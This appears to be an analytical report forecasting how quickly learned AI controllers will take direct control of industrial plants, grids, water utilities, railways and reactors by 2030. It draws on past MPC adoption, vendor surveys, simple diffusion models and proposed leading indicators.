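Controllers also get worse with age, because deposits build up in heat exchangers, feedstocks change, and the plant stops matching the model. Oil & Gas Journal reports that 25 percent of MPC applications fail within months of commissioning and another 40 percent within about three years when they lack support and monitoring. A further 25 percent keep delivering reduced benefits, and 10 percent improve. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) says that owners who skip regular maintenance switch off about 65 percent of projects in the second and third years. That figure probably comes from the Oil & Gas Journal article, which is the first source it cites and whose 25 and 40 percent add up to 65.

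Much of this evidence comes from sources with a commercial interest. The Oil & Gas Journal article leads into a case study of monitoring software. Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019) cites a user survey that found a 30 to 50 percent loss of benefits within three years, and advertises a way to prevent it. Sources other than vendors report milder problems. A Shell survey cited by Oil & Gas Journal found that APC was running 86 percent of the time on average, and the benchmarking firm Solomon found 77 percent at ethylene plants. Forbes and colleagues cite a Japanese survey in which 33 percent of MPC users called dealing with deterioration a major problem. Controller performance clearly does decline over time, but the worst figures describe neglected controllers.

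Running time can also overstate how much a controller contributes. Dhaliwal points out in *Making APC Work* that an application can be online and deliver little, and that the engineers in charge often spend only 15 to 20 percent of their time on APC. A controller would still count as running if operators had set tight limits on what it could change.

A simple model shows how withdrawals affect a growth curve. If the number ever installed grows at a continuous rate g, and owners abandon working controllers at a rate δ, the working share settles at

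g / (g + δ)

If the number of controllers installed grows 20 percent a year, g is 0.18. If 65 percent of controllers are gone after three years, δ is 0.35, and about 34 percent of all those ever installed are working. The number working doubles as fast as the number installed, so counting installations gives the right doubling time but overstates the number working about threefold. If growth slows to 5 percent a year, the working share drifts down towards 12 percent, and for a while the number working falls while the number installed keeps rising.

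This probably applies to learned controllers too, since they also depend on data from a plant that changes. Retraining can fit the controller to the plant again, but somebody has to notice the problem and check the new version.

### Old equipment and copied software

One reason to expect learned control to arrive slowly is that existing equipment stays in use for so long. Jung writes in *Managing the impact of outdated control systems* that many plant control systems are still running twenty years or more after commissioning, while companies typically replace office IT within five. If an old system can't accept outside commands safely, a learned controller may have to wait until the owner replaces it. Railways face a similar delay. Automating an existing metro line requires new signalling, new or heavily modified trains, and protection between platform and track, so operators do best to wait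 until the old assets wear out, according to International Railway Journal. Certification and liability also remain obstacles.

Equipment can't be the whole explanation. A new metro line has no old trains to replace, yet trains still carried staff on about nine-tenths of the metro length that cities added between 2013 and 2020. Cost, unions and caution probably contributed. MPC also needed little new equipment, because it usually writes setpoints to existing PID controllers. It often pays for itself within a year, and it didn't face a certification barrier comparable to a driverless train's. It still took a quarter of a century to become common. This is the best evidence against assuming that control software spreads quickly because it is software.

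Some of the obstacles that slowed MPC have become less important. Early users needed expensive computers, but microprocessors made MPC cheaper and easier, according to the AIChE presentation. Engineering time was another large cost. Desborough and Miller put it at $250 to $1,000 for each model linking one input to one output, and a large controller has hundreds of these models. With 300 models, the engineering would cost $75,000 to $300,000, not counting software, training and disrupted production. AI agents that can analyse plant tests and write control software could cut this cost considerably, though an engineer would still have to disturb a working plant to collect the data.

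The strongest argument for a faster shift is that controllers can be copied, but that depends on whether the equipment is the same everywhere. Qin and Badgwell describe process units as "quite individual", so a second refinery can copy the MPC software but needs its own model. Engines are more uniform, so a vendor might report one automotive application in their survey and sell several thousand copies of the finished controller. A learned controller for a standard chiller or home charger could spread like the engine controller, while one for a distillation column is more likely to spread slowly, as MPC did.

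Learned systems could spread faster than the earlier technologies did, because an update can turn an existing advanced process control (APC) controller into a learned one. In 1999, AspenTech and Honeywell accounted for more than half of the applications in the survey. If the market is still that concentrated, a few companies could offer such an update to thousands of sites. Each owner would still have to install it and fit it to the plant, and judging by past experience, many of the controllers would be switched off at the time.

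## Forecasts and leading indicators

Older automation took from 25 to more than 50 years to spread, so its history is consistent with a wide range of forecasts. Vendors and analysts have published much more specific predictions about AI in infrastructure, but few concern whether learned systems will be allowed to operate equipment, and hardly any are precise enough to check.

### Forecasts that are hard to score

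In January 2025, the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that 40 percent of power and utility companies would have "AI-driven operators in control rooms" by 2027. Gartner doesn't define the term. It suggests software that does an operator's job, but Gartner's headline refers only to "AI adoption", and its advice includes training staff to interpret the AI's output. The prediction may already be true if a learned demand forecast on a control-room screen counts, but 40 percent is far too high if the software has to open breakers without approval.

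Gartner (2026) also predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down "national critical infrastructure" in a G20 country by 2028. This is closer to a forecast about control, because software that only gives advice can't shut anything down by itself. Gartner's example is a model that misclassifies normal demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner doesn't specify how large or long the shutdown has to be, and "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year.

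Neither forecast comes with a probability, so neither can be given a Brier score, the usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts. The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If no shutdown happens, a forecaster who put the chance of one at 60 percent scores 0.36, and one who put it at 95 percent scores 0.90.

In a third forecast, quoted in Itential's *Gartner predicts 2026 AI agents will reshape infrastructure operations*, Gartner expects the share of IT operations workflows with a human in the loop to fall from 95 percent in 2025 to 40 percent by 2028. The forecast gives a starting value and a date, as a forecast of learned control should. But it covers servers and computer networks, where staff can often reverse a bad change within minutes, rather than valves, breakers or signals.

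Executives' expectations go back further, so the dates for some of them have passed. Yokogawa (2020) reported that 64 percent of 504 decision-makers in process industries expected fully autonomous operations by 2030. Yokogawa's *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy* (2020) defines this as level 5, at which operations are "completely autonomous" and integrated with supply chains. Control Global's *Two-thirds of process firms expect autonomous operations* gives the full series of 1 percent for 2020, 19 percent for 2023 and 64 percent for 2030.

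The 19 percent was almost certainly too high, since learned control of just two valves at Yokkaichi was still news in March 2023.

Executives' own ratings suggest the opposite. Schneider Electric (2026) reports that close to a third of operations in energy and chemicals are already fully autonomous, which would make Yokogawa's respondents look cautious. But four months earlier, Schneider Electric's *Middle East sets the pace for autonomous operations in energy sector* (2025) placed the global energy sector typically at level 1 or 2. The average in the later survey was 3.52, on what appears to be the same scale. A sector can't advance that far in four months, so the difference must come from who answered or how they understood the levels.

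A follow-up survey by Yokogawa (2022) has a similar problem. In September 2021, 51 percent of respondents said they were expanding industrial autonomy across several facilities or business functions. Yokogawa's own learning software was then still only advising operators at Yokkaichi. Almost half of the respondents also called the lack of a clear roadmap their biggest challenge, which is odd if most were already expanding.

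Other surveys measure companies' plans and expectations for automation. Siemens' *AI to power the next phase of clean energy transition* finds that 59 percent of energy leaders plan major investments in autonomous systems for grids. In PwC's *Global Industrial Manufacturing Sector Outlook* (2026), the share of manufacturers with highly automated key processes is expected to grow from 18 to 50 percent by 2030. In Britain, 36 percent of energy and chemical companies aim for full autonomy within five years, according to Electrical Times (2026). These figures suggest that vendors will find customers, but a company can spend heavily on automation and still require human approval for every action.

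The grid analysts Aguirre and Skinner are more cautious. They expect AI in grid operations to scale only where it strengthens operators' control. Their forecast fits most of the evidence from control rooms but is hard to score. With Swissgrid's autopilot, operators stopped approving each activation and supervised instead, which could count for or against the forecast.

Forecasting platforms write much better questions, but about different events. RAND's question about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries requires measurable disruption and lists the sectors that count. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* covers AI that breaks into systems such as power-grid controls on its own initiative by the end of 2045. Neither question covers owners who deliberately hand over control. In an interview in Asterisk's *How Long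 Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a far more extreme case, in which AI could keep its own power plants running if all humans died, but this concerns what AI is able to do rather than what people permit it to do.

A question about permission could be nearly as short as Gartner's forecasts, and it could be answered from the operators' public statements: "By 31 December 2028, will at least two European transmission operators other than Swissgrid confirm that software with a learned forecast activates balancing reserve without a person approving each activation?"

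### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of plants

Forecasts of AI itself have been checked more thoroughly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the only group to overestimate it, and they did so slightly.

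Some forecasts fell far short of actual AI progress. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

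Todd forecast slower progress than occurred, and says one big reason is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Another mistake was underestimating how quickly low scores rise. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to go from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20 percent.

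Some forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that its measurable parts had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

Forecast errors have been largest for the models themselves and smaller for the rest of the economy. FrontierMath scores reached nearly three times Todd's forecast three months before the forecast date. Most forecasters expected 4 percent of work tasks to be done with AI help at the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7 percent, or 1.4 times as high. They correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Control of physical plant is probably closer to these economic measures than to model scores, because it needs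 equipment, approvals and somebody who accepts liability.

Driverless cars need all of those too, and McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of industry leaders, reports longer timelines and higher development costs for them. Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly* says these leaders now expect large-scale robotaxi use worldwide in 2030 instead of 2029, and viable private driverless cars in 2032 instead of 2030. But people in that industry have reasons to be optimistic, as the leaders of AI companies do, so the later dates may reflect who answered as much as any difference between cars and software.

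How far Todd's finding carries over depends on what a site is waiting for. Suppose a grid operator would wait two years for good enough software, then need six more for a new control system, security approval and a liability agreement. If the software arrives in half the expected time, the total falls only from eight years to seven. If the operator can do the other work while it waits, the total is six years either way. At a plant that would need six years for the software and then two for everything else, getting the software in half the expected time would save three years.

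The column at Yokkaichi was more like that plant, because neither the plant control system nor advanced process control (APC) could do the job. Forecasters should therefore expect to underestimate the pace mainly for tasks that no existing controller can handle. They could also underestimate it elsewhere if AI agents make simulators and control software much cheaper to build. Revenue is a weaker guide, since a company can buy coding help with a credit card and cancel it a month later.

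### The path of one site

One way to forecast control is to follow a site through stages. Engineers train the learned system in a simulator, then let it advise operators, then close the loop on one unit. If that goes well, the owner makes it routine, and later copies it to other units or sites. With T₁ to T₄ as the waits between the five stages, the time from the start of a project to the first copy is

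T = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄

At Yokkaichi, the system spent about 11 months in the simulator and 6 months giving advice, and was formally adopted 14 months after closed-loop control began. No second installation has followed yet. In May 2026, 38 months after formal adoption, Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reported that engineers there were still exploring other parts of the site.

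An unfinished wait is still informative. If a site has the same chance of moving on every month, and the average wait is m years, then

P(still waiting after t years) = e^(−t/m)

If the average wait were one year, a site would have only a 4 percent chance of still waiting after 38 months. The chance would be about 20 percent if the average were two years, and 53 percent if it were five. Data from one site can therefore nearly rule out an average of one year but can't distinguish two years from five. The measured wait also depends on what counts as a copy. Yokogawa's software was controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili plant by October 2025, so the vendor repeated its success before the owner did.

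Many projects never reach the next stage, which makes the number of sites in advisory mode awkward to interpret. If that number is fairly steady, then

new closed-loop sites per year = A × q / w

where A is the number of sites in advisory mode, q the share that eventually move on, and w the average stay in years. Take 60 advisory sites, half of which will move on. If they stay for one year on average, 30 sites close the loop each year. If they stay for three years, only 10 do. A survey that finds twice as many advisory sites as before may have found a wave of future controllers or a growing pile of stalled projects, and the two are easy to separate by asking when the advice began.

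Owners can extend learned control to more sites sooner if they first test it at a site similar to others they run. The German chemical company Evonik, which is developing autonomous control with Siemens, prefers to test at a major site that has several comparable counterparts around the world. Chemical Processing quotes Henrik Hahn of Evonik as saying that functions will begin in "observe/advisory modes" before moving to closed loop. Evonik is still at the pilot stage and has not yet repeated the system at other sites. ENEOS Materials instead chose a column with an unusual problem at Yokkaichi, which strengthened the case for learned control there but probably made the result harder to reuse.

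The barriers that executives name delay projects at different stages. In Schneider Electric's survey, 34 percent named high upfront costs and 30 percent named legacy systems. Upfront costs mostly delay the start of a project, so cheaper engineering would help there. Legacy control systems cause trouble when engineers give the learned system direct control, and again each time they copy it to another site, because that site may have different equipment.

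### Early counts and the ceiling

The second model ignores individual sites and follows their total. New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of places to go. The logistic curve describes this:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

N(t) is the number of sites after t years, N₀ is the number at the start, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when N(t) is far below the ceiling. At t = 0, the exponential term is 1 and the formula gives N₀. As t grows, that term shrinks towards zero and N(t) approaches K.

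The inputs in this example are invented. There are now 20 sites (N₀), and the initial doubling time is 1.5 years, so r is ln 2 / 1.5, or about 0.46. The ceiling (K) is either 200 or 5,000 sites. Three years is two doubling times, so e^(−rt) is 0.25. With the lower ceiling, (K − N₀)/N₀ is 9, and the number of sites after three years (N) is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.25), or about 62. With the higher ceiling, (K − N₀)/N₀ is 249, and N is 5,000 / (1 + 249 × 0.25), or about 79.

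| Years from now | Ceiling of 200 | Ceiling of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 32 |
| 3 | 62 | 79 |
| 5 | 106 | 195 |
| 10 | 184 | 1,449 |

After ten years the totals differ by a factor of eight, but after three years ordinary counting errors could hide the difference. A register that missed 17 of 79 sites would show 62. The growth rate is also uncertain. A ceiling of 5,000 with a doubling time of 1.83 years also gives 62 sites after three years, but about 750 after ten. Early counts therefore can't establish the ceiling, even if a curve fits them well.

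A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling by counting the places where owners would want learned control and could allow it. A low ceiling makes sense if owners use learned control only where nothing else has worked. A ceiling of 5,000 might make sense if updates turn existing controllers into learned ones, since vendors had reported 4,600 applications of model predictive control by 1999. Nogay uses the same curve for autonomy and attributes its ceiling to regulation, safety and institutions, but doesn't estimate it. The formula treats the ceiling as fixed, but a new law or a change in insurance terms could raise or lower it within a year.

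The time it takes one site to lead to another connects the two models. If every site leads to one more after an average of m years, the total at first doubles every m × ln 2 years. A doubling time of 1.5 years would require each site to lead to another about every 2.2 years, which is faster than ENEOS Materials has done. Vendors can make up for owners who are slow to add sites by finding new customers.

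### Signs that might come before control

A useful leading indicator appears before a learned system is given direct control, and appears less often where control is not later given. The table lists eight candidates. Only the lead time for the advisory period comes from dated cases, and the other lead times are guesses.

| Sign | What it may predict | How early | Who can observe it | How it can mislead |
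|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access in a tender | The buyer wants the option of control | 1 to 3 years | Anyone, if the buyer is public | The buyer may never switch it on |
| Length of the advisory period | A decision on control, if the trial has an end date | 6 to 16 months | Owner and vendor | A long period may mean a stalled project |
| Share of advice accepted unchanged | Operators would tolerate control | Months | Owner, from its logs | Operators may approve unread, or be too busy to use good advice |
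| Fewer operators per shift | The owner will find control hard to take back | Usually after the grant | Owner, unions, some regulators | Retirements and remote operation also shrink crews |
| Certified products | Learned systems in protection, railways and aircraft | 1 to 5 years | Anyone, from public certificates | Routine plant control may not need a certificate |
| Insurers' terms | Which owners can afford the risk | About a year | Insurers, brokers, owners | A general AI exclusion may concern chatbots |
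| Rules that name closed loop | When owners will hurry or wait | 1 year or more | Anyone | The rule may come years before any system, or after it |
| Same owner repeats a project at a second site | Growth across a sector | 1 to 3 years | Often public | The second project may only give advice |

Most published cases are successes, and this limits any test on past cases. Let p be the share of sites that will get learned control within two years, h the share of those sites that show the sign beforehand, and f the share of the other sites that show it. Then

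P(control, given the sign) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 5 percent of sites give the software direct control (p), and a leading sign appears at 80 percent of those sites (h) and 20 percent of the others (f). A site with the sign then has a 17 percent chance of giving the software control. If f is 60 percent, the chance is only 7 percent, barely above the 5 percent for any site. Success stories help researchers estimate h but provide almost no information about f. To estimate f, researchers have to follow sites where the software still only advises.

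The length of the advisory period does fairly well in this test. Yokkaichi moved to direct control after 6 months, and Google probably did so within about 16. Google's Green Light has been suggesting signal timings since 2023, and Deutsche Bahn's dispatchers have received recommendations since the early 2020s, but neither project has announced a move to control. A project that has been advisory for more than two years with no end date has probably stalled at that stage. This indicator would have missed Yokogawa's Komagane factory and the beverage plant that put its cleaning system under learned control, because neither seems to have had an advisory stage.

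A high acceptance rate would not have worked as a leading indicator at Swissgrid, which automated the task even though operators hardly used the advice. The reason for each refusal would be more useful than the rate, because refusing advice for lack of time to read it supports giving the system direct control, while refusing it because it seems wrong counts against doing so.

Write access is most useful as an indicator when it is missing. A learned system with a read-only connection can't send a setpoint, so its owner would have to change the connection before granting control. The presence of write access is much weaker evidence, since many ordinary controllers have accepted outside setpoints for decades. None of the dated cases has a public tender, so the lead time of one to three years is untested. The dispatch system in Xinchang would be a good first test if State Grid bought it through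 a tender.

Crew sizes seem to change too late to be a leading indicator. Operators at Yokkaichi kept watching the column after they stopped moving its valves. Metros took staff off trains only long after the trains could drive themselves. In Yokogawa's 2020 survey, 11 percent of respondents described their process operations as unattended, and 25 percent expected them to be by 2023. Only 22 percent counted optimising staffing among their top four priorities. A shrinking crew is better evidence of how hard it would be to withdraw control than of when an owner will grant it.

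Certification of learned controllers would probably have been a poor leading indicator of the projects at Komagane, Yokkaichi and Fadhili. Accounts of those projects mention no such certificate, and the two process plants kept their existing interlocks. Certification should be a better indicator for emergency shutdown systems, aircraft and railway signalling, where a regulator has to approve the function itself.

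Rules have a mixed record as leading indicators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's scale has a level for AI that operates equipment under human oversight, but no operating reactor is known to have reached it. Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plants came before closed-loop control at Yokkaichi. The EU offers a better test because its requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and mostly exempt systems already in use. If owners respond to rules, installations of new safety components at designated utilities should cluster just before that date.

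Insurers' terms are the least tested sign because none of the published cases mentions them, but they could be valuable. An insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk, so a lower premium for a plant under learned control would be stronger evidence than a vendor's press release. A broker could collect policy wording without naming the plants.

When an owner extends a learned system's control to a second site, that may be the best sign that the sector is about to change, though it comes too late to predict the first grant of control. By then the owner has seen the running costs and the failures and still wants more. ENEOS Materials has not added a second site after more than four years of closed-loop control. A forecaster who used this sign in 2022 would have expected slow growth, which has been right so far for ENEOS Materials.

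Two conditions together fit the known cases better than any single sign: software can reach the equipment, and operators have come to find carrying out each action a burden. Google, Yokkaichi and Swissgrid met both. California's outage software has no breakers to operate, and Green Light needs an engineer to enter its timings. This rule is suspect because it comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on projects that are still in advisory mode.

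### Ranges for the end of 2030

The process-plant forecast covers the world's roughly 700 refineries. Nobody has counted how many have a learned system in closed loop, so the forecast assumes 1 to 2 percent, or 7 to 14 refineries. The slow case uses the 4.7-year doubling time of model predictive control in the late 1990s, which multiplies that number by 1.8 in four years. The fast case uses the 1.5-year doubling time from the logistic example, which multiplies it by 6.3. The result is between 13 and 89 refineries, or about 2 to 13 percent. A ceiling of 200 refineries would lower the top of the range to about 9 percent.

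The other ranges rest more on judgement. Each is meant to contain the true value about four times in five. A site counts only if a learned system acts without approval for each action for at least half of the equipment's operating hours in 2030. Conventional APC doesn't count.

| What to count | Range | Assumption that drives it | Observation that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres with learned control of cooling | 10 to 35% | Similar equipment makes copying cheap, and mistakes do little harm | Higher if a major chiller maker switches it on by default; lower if Google confirms a return to advice |
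| Refineries with at least one unit under learned control | 2 to 13% | Owners start separate projects | Higher if a large APC vendor adds a learned model in a routine update; lower if early adopters still have no second unit in 2028 |
| European transmission operators whose learned forecast activates reserve | 2 to 10 of about 40 | Some neighbours copy Swissgrid | Higher if two more confirm it by the end of 2027; lower if Swissgrid restores approval |
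| European and North American transmission operators with learned control of breakers | 0 to 2 | Liability and security rules stay much as they are | Higher if any utility reports learned switching orders in production |
| Large water utilities with learned control of pumps | 3 to 15% | Simple fitted forecasts, like the Dutch ones, don't count | Higher if tenders start to require write access |
| Large water utilities with learned control of chlorine dosing | 0 to 2% | Utilities hand over pumps first | Higher if a health regulator approves a trial without an operator |
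| Commercial reactors with learned control of reactor power or cooling | 0 or 1 | Approval takes years, and large reactors gain little | Higher if an owner applies for a licence change by 2028 |
| US traffic signals with learned timing | 1 to 5% | Thousands of cities and counties decide separately | Higher if a big signal vendor includes it in standard software |
| National railways whose learned dispatcher sets main-line routes | 0 to 3 | Railways can't easily test on one signal | Higher if one railway ends approval on a busy line |

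Most of the systems covered by these forecast ranges would write setpoints or schedules. The main exception is systems that would operate breakers, and their range is among the lowest. If AI ability turns out better or worse than expected, the refinery forecast should change more than the reactor forecast, because a better controller doesn't shorten a reactor's licence review.

China's local grids could change faster than anything in the table. If the agent in Xinchang really acted without a dispatcher's approval, State Grid could copy it across many counties without persuading thousands of separate owners. A reasonable range for the number of counties using such an agent in 2030 is 5 to 300, which is too wide to be very useful. The command log from June 2026 would narrow that range more than any model, because it would show whether the agent acted without approval.

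Home batteries and car chargers may already outnumber every other kind of equipment under learned control, or most of them may still follow fixed rules. Without a current count, forecasting a percentage for 2030 would also require guessing today's figure. Vendors could supply that figure by publishing how many megawatts their software can control without the owner's approval, and which part of that software is learned.

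Some of the grid forecasts can be checked well before 2030. New York's utilities have to report their uses of AI twice a year, so their second filings should be due around May 2027. If one of them lists a learned system that operates transmission breakers without approval, the forecast range of 0 to 2 operators will need to be raised immediately. If none does, that will support the range only slightly, because those utilities are a small share of the operators on the two continents it covers.
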